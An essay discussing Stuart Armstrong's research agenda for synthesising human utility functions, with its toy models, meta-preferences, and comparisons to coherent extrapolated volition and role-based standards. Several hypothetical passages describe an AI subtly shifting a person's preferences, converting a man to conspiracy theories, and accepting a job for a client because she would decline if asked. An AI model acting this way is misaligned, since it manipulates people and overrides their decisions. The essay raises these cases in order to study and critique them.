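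Armstrong replied that the person needs a third preference, an explicit one for having all needs met over extreme poverty. Suppose this preference pairs each poverty world with a world where all needs are met, and assigns −1 to the first and 1 to the second.

| World | Two chains only | Third preference added, same weight | Third preference added, triple weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, no safety net | −1 | −2 | −4 |
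| Poverty, safety net | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Needs met, little connection | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Needs met, more connection | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With equal weights, poverty with a safety net still ties with having one's needs met but having little connection. The repair therefore requires both a comparison that links the chains and a measure of how strong that comparison is.

Another commenter found that the numbers depend on how finely somebody divides up the worlds. If one chain has four worlds and another has three, their best worlds get 3 and 2. But if we split the worst world of the shorter chain into three that differ only in one atom's position, and the person very slightly prefers some positions to others, that chain has five worlds. Its best world then gets 4 and outranks the best world of the other chain. Armstrong answered that such a slight preference should be a separate partial preference with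 a very low weight.

Mara's choice raises the same difficulty, though it doesn't involve atoms. Suppose the machine has extended her wishes into one ranking by career and another by family. By career, S, S+, A and A+ score −3, −1, 1 and 3. By family, A and A+ tie at −1, and S and S+ tie at 1. With equal weights, A+ has the highest total, at 2, and the machine sends her abroad. S+, staying with better pay, comes first only if family has more than twice the weight of career. Career has this advantage because the four worlds differ across four levels of career but only two of family.

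Armstrong would take the weights from how strongly Mara holds each preference, and from any trade-offs she already makes in her mental models. This raises the common-scale problem again, with her feelings as the scale. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong works through the whole procedure for an imaginary robot. A commenter there notes that people find it hard to use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not realise it. Even with perfect measurements, Mara may feel strongly about both lives and have no view about how the feelings compare, but the procedure will rank the two lives anyway.

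### What replaced the first rule

Armstrong later marked this model obsolete, and two posts from September 2019 replaced it. *Toy model piece #4* uses one-to-one maps instead of preorders and no longer compares worlds across chains. Each partial preference determines only the differences in utility within a chain.

*Toy model piece #5* explains what goes wrong if we give every preference a utility function over all worlds and add the functions together. Its example has five equally weighted comparisons. With drinks in place of Armstrong's letters, someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, coffee to water, tea to milk, and tea to juice. Under this earlier method, each comparison adds half a point to the preferred drink and subtracts half a point from the other.

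| Drink | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0.67 |
| Tea | 1 | 0 |
| Water | −1 | −0.67 |
| Milk | −0.5 | −1 |
| Juice | −0.5 | −1 |

The old method ranks coffee and tea equally, although the person prefers coffee to tea. This happens because the person prefers tea to more drinks than they prefer coffee to, and tea would rank above coffee if they preferred it to one more.

The new method treats each comparison as a kind of spring. A preference of weight *w* pulls its two worlds towards a distance of *w* apart, and the utilities settle where the total strain is lowest. If preference *i* ranks *x*<sub>*i*</sub> above *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, they minimise

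Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> ( *w*<sub>*i*</sub> − [*U*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *U*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>)] )².

The weight appears twice because Armstrong thinks that, for people, it measures both how much better one world is and how much the person cares about getting the order right, and that the two usually go together. Coffee and water end up 4/3 apart, a compromise between the distance of 2 implied by going through tea and the distance of 1 implied by comparing them directly.

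The new method ranks coffee above tea however many other drinks tea beats, but it also ranks water above milk, two drinks the person has never compared. Water and milk would have tied at −1 if she hadn't said that she prefers coffee to water. Water lost that comparison, and the result already followed from her other answers, yet including it moved water above milk.

The objection about poverty still applies, because the new method also gives two groups of worlds the same average when no series of comparisons connects them. When asked why in the comments on *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong said that we have no information to tell the groups apart. This default is reasonable for drinks, but for poverty and plenty, somebody has to notice the missing comparison before the machine acts on the result.

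### Preferences about preferences

People also have views about what they want, such as wishing they were more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and lets them raise or lower the weights of other preferences. The robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* sorts red cubes, called rubes, and blue eggs, called bleggs. It prefers a rube in the rube bin to one in the blegg bin with a weight of 20, and it prefers the rube bin to the floor and the floor to the blegg bin with a weight of 12 each. The matching preferences for bleggs are each 3 points weaker. The spring method makes a correctly sorted rube worth 10.46 and a correctly sorted blegg worth 8.60.

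The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, that it should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. This moves each weight one point towards its counterpart, so 20 becomes 19 and 17 becomes 18. A sorted rube is now worth about 9.84 and a sorted blegg about 9.22. If the meta-preference had a weight of 1.5, they would be worth the same.

The rule about equal averages causes trouble here too. The robot dislikes seeing objects travel along a conveyor belt and out of the room. It has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor, so the two groups of worlds get the same average. A blegg at the start of the belt therefore gets +2, as if that were a better place for it than the floor. Armstrong finds these values very odd. Another meta-preference, that only preferences involving the bins should matter, removes them because its weight of 2 is enough to cancel both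 of the robot's preferences about the belt. But this works only because Armstrong gave the robot a meta-preference that happened to correct the mistake, and a person might not have one.

Preferences about what kind of person to be may need to be combined differently. Mara wants her father to be looked after, and she may also want to be someone who looks after him. Excellent care from a nurse might do little to make up for her absence. Armstrong therefore suggests combining some of these "identity preferences" using a smoothed minimum, which depends mostly on the least satisfied one, rather than adding them up.

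He has no full solution for meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as "simple meta-preferences should count for less", which is itself simple. He worries more about people's tendency to reject values because someone has imposed them. If a machine tells Mara what she really prefers, she will probably say it's wrong, whatever it has told her. He suggests letting her help construct the ordering. He also suggests that, if we are confident the result is safe, we might want the machine to subtly shift her preferences towards it. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would rebel more and trust the machine less. Her agreement afterwards would also be worthless as evidence, as Bob's approval of conspiracy theories was after the machine had converted him.

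Other critics think the procedure trusts meta-preferences too much. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Dai raised a similar concern, and Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to a person's ordinary preferences than to her meta-preferences. That may well be wise, but it means that Armstrong, rather than the person, decides how to combine her preferences.

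### How good does the result have to be?

No machine could carry out the whole procedure, which requires millions of answers to questions that nobody will ask. Armstrong expects even a poor approximation to avoid the worst outcomes. He imagines a machine that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He argues that a very intelligent machine would find it as obvious as we do that most people would hate total loneliness.

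Dai asked how the machine's intelligence could help if a separate algorithm had already produced its utility function. Armstrong explained that he meant a machine that uses its intelligence to approximate the ideal result of the procedure. Such a machine would need that ideal as its goal from the start, and he says that more research is needed on how to specify it. Without this, even a close approximation could be dangerous, because Cross and colleagues proved that a utility function can match human utility almost everywhere and still rank the worst possible world highest.

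### Is there a true ordering to find?

One commenter on the agenda thinks it's a mistake to talk about finding out what Mara really prefers, because she is a cluster of atoms, and preferences appear only when somebody describes the atoms at a certain level of detail. Once we have chosen how to describe people and how to learn about them, there are no further true preferences to check the result against. The most a machine can do is model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely agrees, and speaks of "synthesising" a utility function rather than learning one. He accepts that other reasonable choices would produce other functions, but hopes they would all be good enough.

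*Some Comments* argues that values show up at a narrow level of detail between biology and population statistics, and that a machine trained only to predict people will tend to describe them in finer detail. If such a machine records someone's wish to stay healthy as a wish about her present organs, it won't give her an artificial heart that she would gladly accept. The essay also compares Armstrong's procedure to early image recognition, where researchers designed the parts by hand and later got better results from bigger models with fewer hand-designed parts.

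A commenter on the essay was more optimistic, arguing that human brains also encode the world in different ways, yet travellers learn the values of people in foreign countries reasonably well. He suggested that a machine list every reasonable way to extend what it has learned, then ask people about cases where the extensions disagree. The essay's author answered that people who agree about everyday life often disagree about trolley problems and utopias, and that their answers about the distant future are likely to be contradictory, so asking more questions might not help.

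Even if there is no true ordering, some models of Mara can still be much better than others. A model in which she wants her father neglected contradicts nearly every comparison in her head. But a model that gives her career a weight of 0.45 might fit those comparisons as well as one that gives it 0.55. Her ordering seems to be literally constructed only where it has a gap like this, because a complete ranking then has to draw on something other than her own preferences.

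Dai's deeper worry was that some moral theory might be correct, yet guide only a small share of what happens in the universe because machines had locked in what people happen to want now. Armstrong thinks this is unlikely, though he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory.

### What people would want if they knew more

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more idealised target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose someone wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense she wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this her volition. He extends the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be. A machine built to this proposal would act for humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

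Armstrong's procedure also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular man because she thinks it will make her happy and respected, the procedure records that she wants happiness and respect, and would steer her away from him if she were wrong. But it does little else to improve her preferences. If she is bigoted, and her bigotry neither rests on a factual mistake nor conflicts with her meta-preferences, her utility function will include it.

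He stops there because he distrusts long extrapolation. In the right circumstances, people can come to endorse almost anything, and the preferences of someone who reflects for a very long time may simply drift. So he discards whatever a person would say only in highly unusual situations, including the ones Yudkowsky describes. But if a person wishes now that her preferences were more like those of her wiser self, he counts that wish as one of her meta-preferences.

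Armstrong's proposal can make a person's present faults permanent, while Yudkowsky's can produce a better-informed version of her whose wishes the original person would reject. Different ways of informing her might also produce different versions. If Mara spent ten simulated years learning about life abroad before she learned about her father's illness, she might rank the two lives differently than if she had learned about the illness first. Knowing more is a well-defined ideal only if the order of learning makes no difference in the end.

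### Standards suited to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects satisfying people's preferences as the goal of alignment. It argues that people's values may have no common measure, that a rational agent needn't maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

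For example, Mara's careers adviser might have duties that a machine that only satisfied her preferences would not. The adviser might have a duty to tell her about a job even if it predicts that she would rather not have known, and a duty not to help her punish her brother, however much she wants to.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, extends the criticism to institutions. An AI system that serves a company's aims perfectly can still do harm if those aims conflict with what other people value. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which distinguish people's lasting values from passing wants and can be applied to new situations by reasoning. They think preference orderings and utility functions do both badly.

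A defender of preference orderings can accept much of this. Values without a common measure count against a single utility function, but an incomplete ordering can represent them with a set of functions. Passing wants and lasting values can have separate orderings, as today's Mara and next year's Mara do. An ordering leaves out Mara's reasons, but it records the result when she weighs them to compare two particular worlds. It also describes what she wants without implying that anyone should provide it.

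Standards for a role also don't remove the need for a preference ordering. A careers adviser could be honest, harm nobody and respect Mara's decisions, and still have to choose which of 200 vacancies to show her first. To choose well, it has to estimate how she would rank them. The people who negotiate the adviser's standards will likewise need some idea of how they themselves rank the possible results.

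This defence means giving up the claim that satisfying preferences is all a machine should do, which seems worthwhile. A standard can guide the adviser where a gap in Mara's ordering leaves nothing to act on. The machine that found her a job near her father calculated that it should accept on her behalf because she would decline if asked. A rule that advisers don't accept jobs for their clients would have stopped it, without anyone having to work out how much her career is worth.
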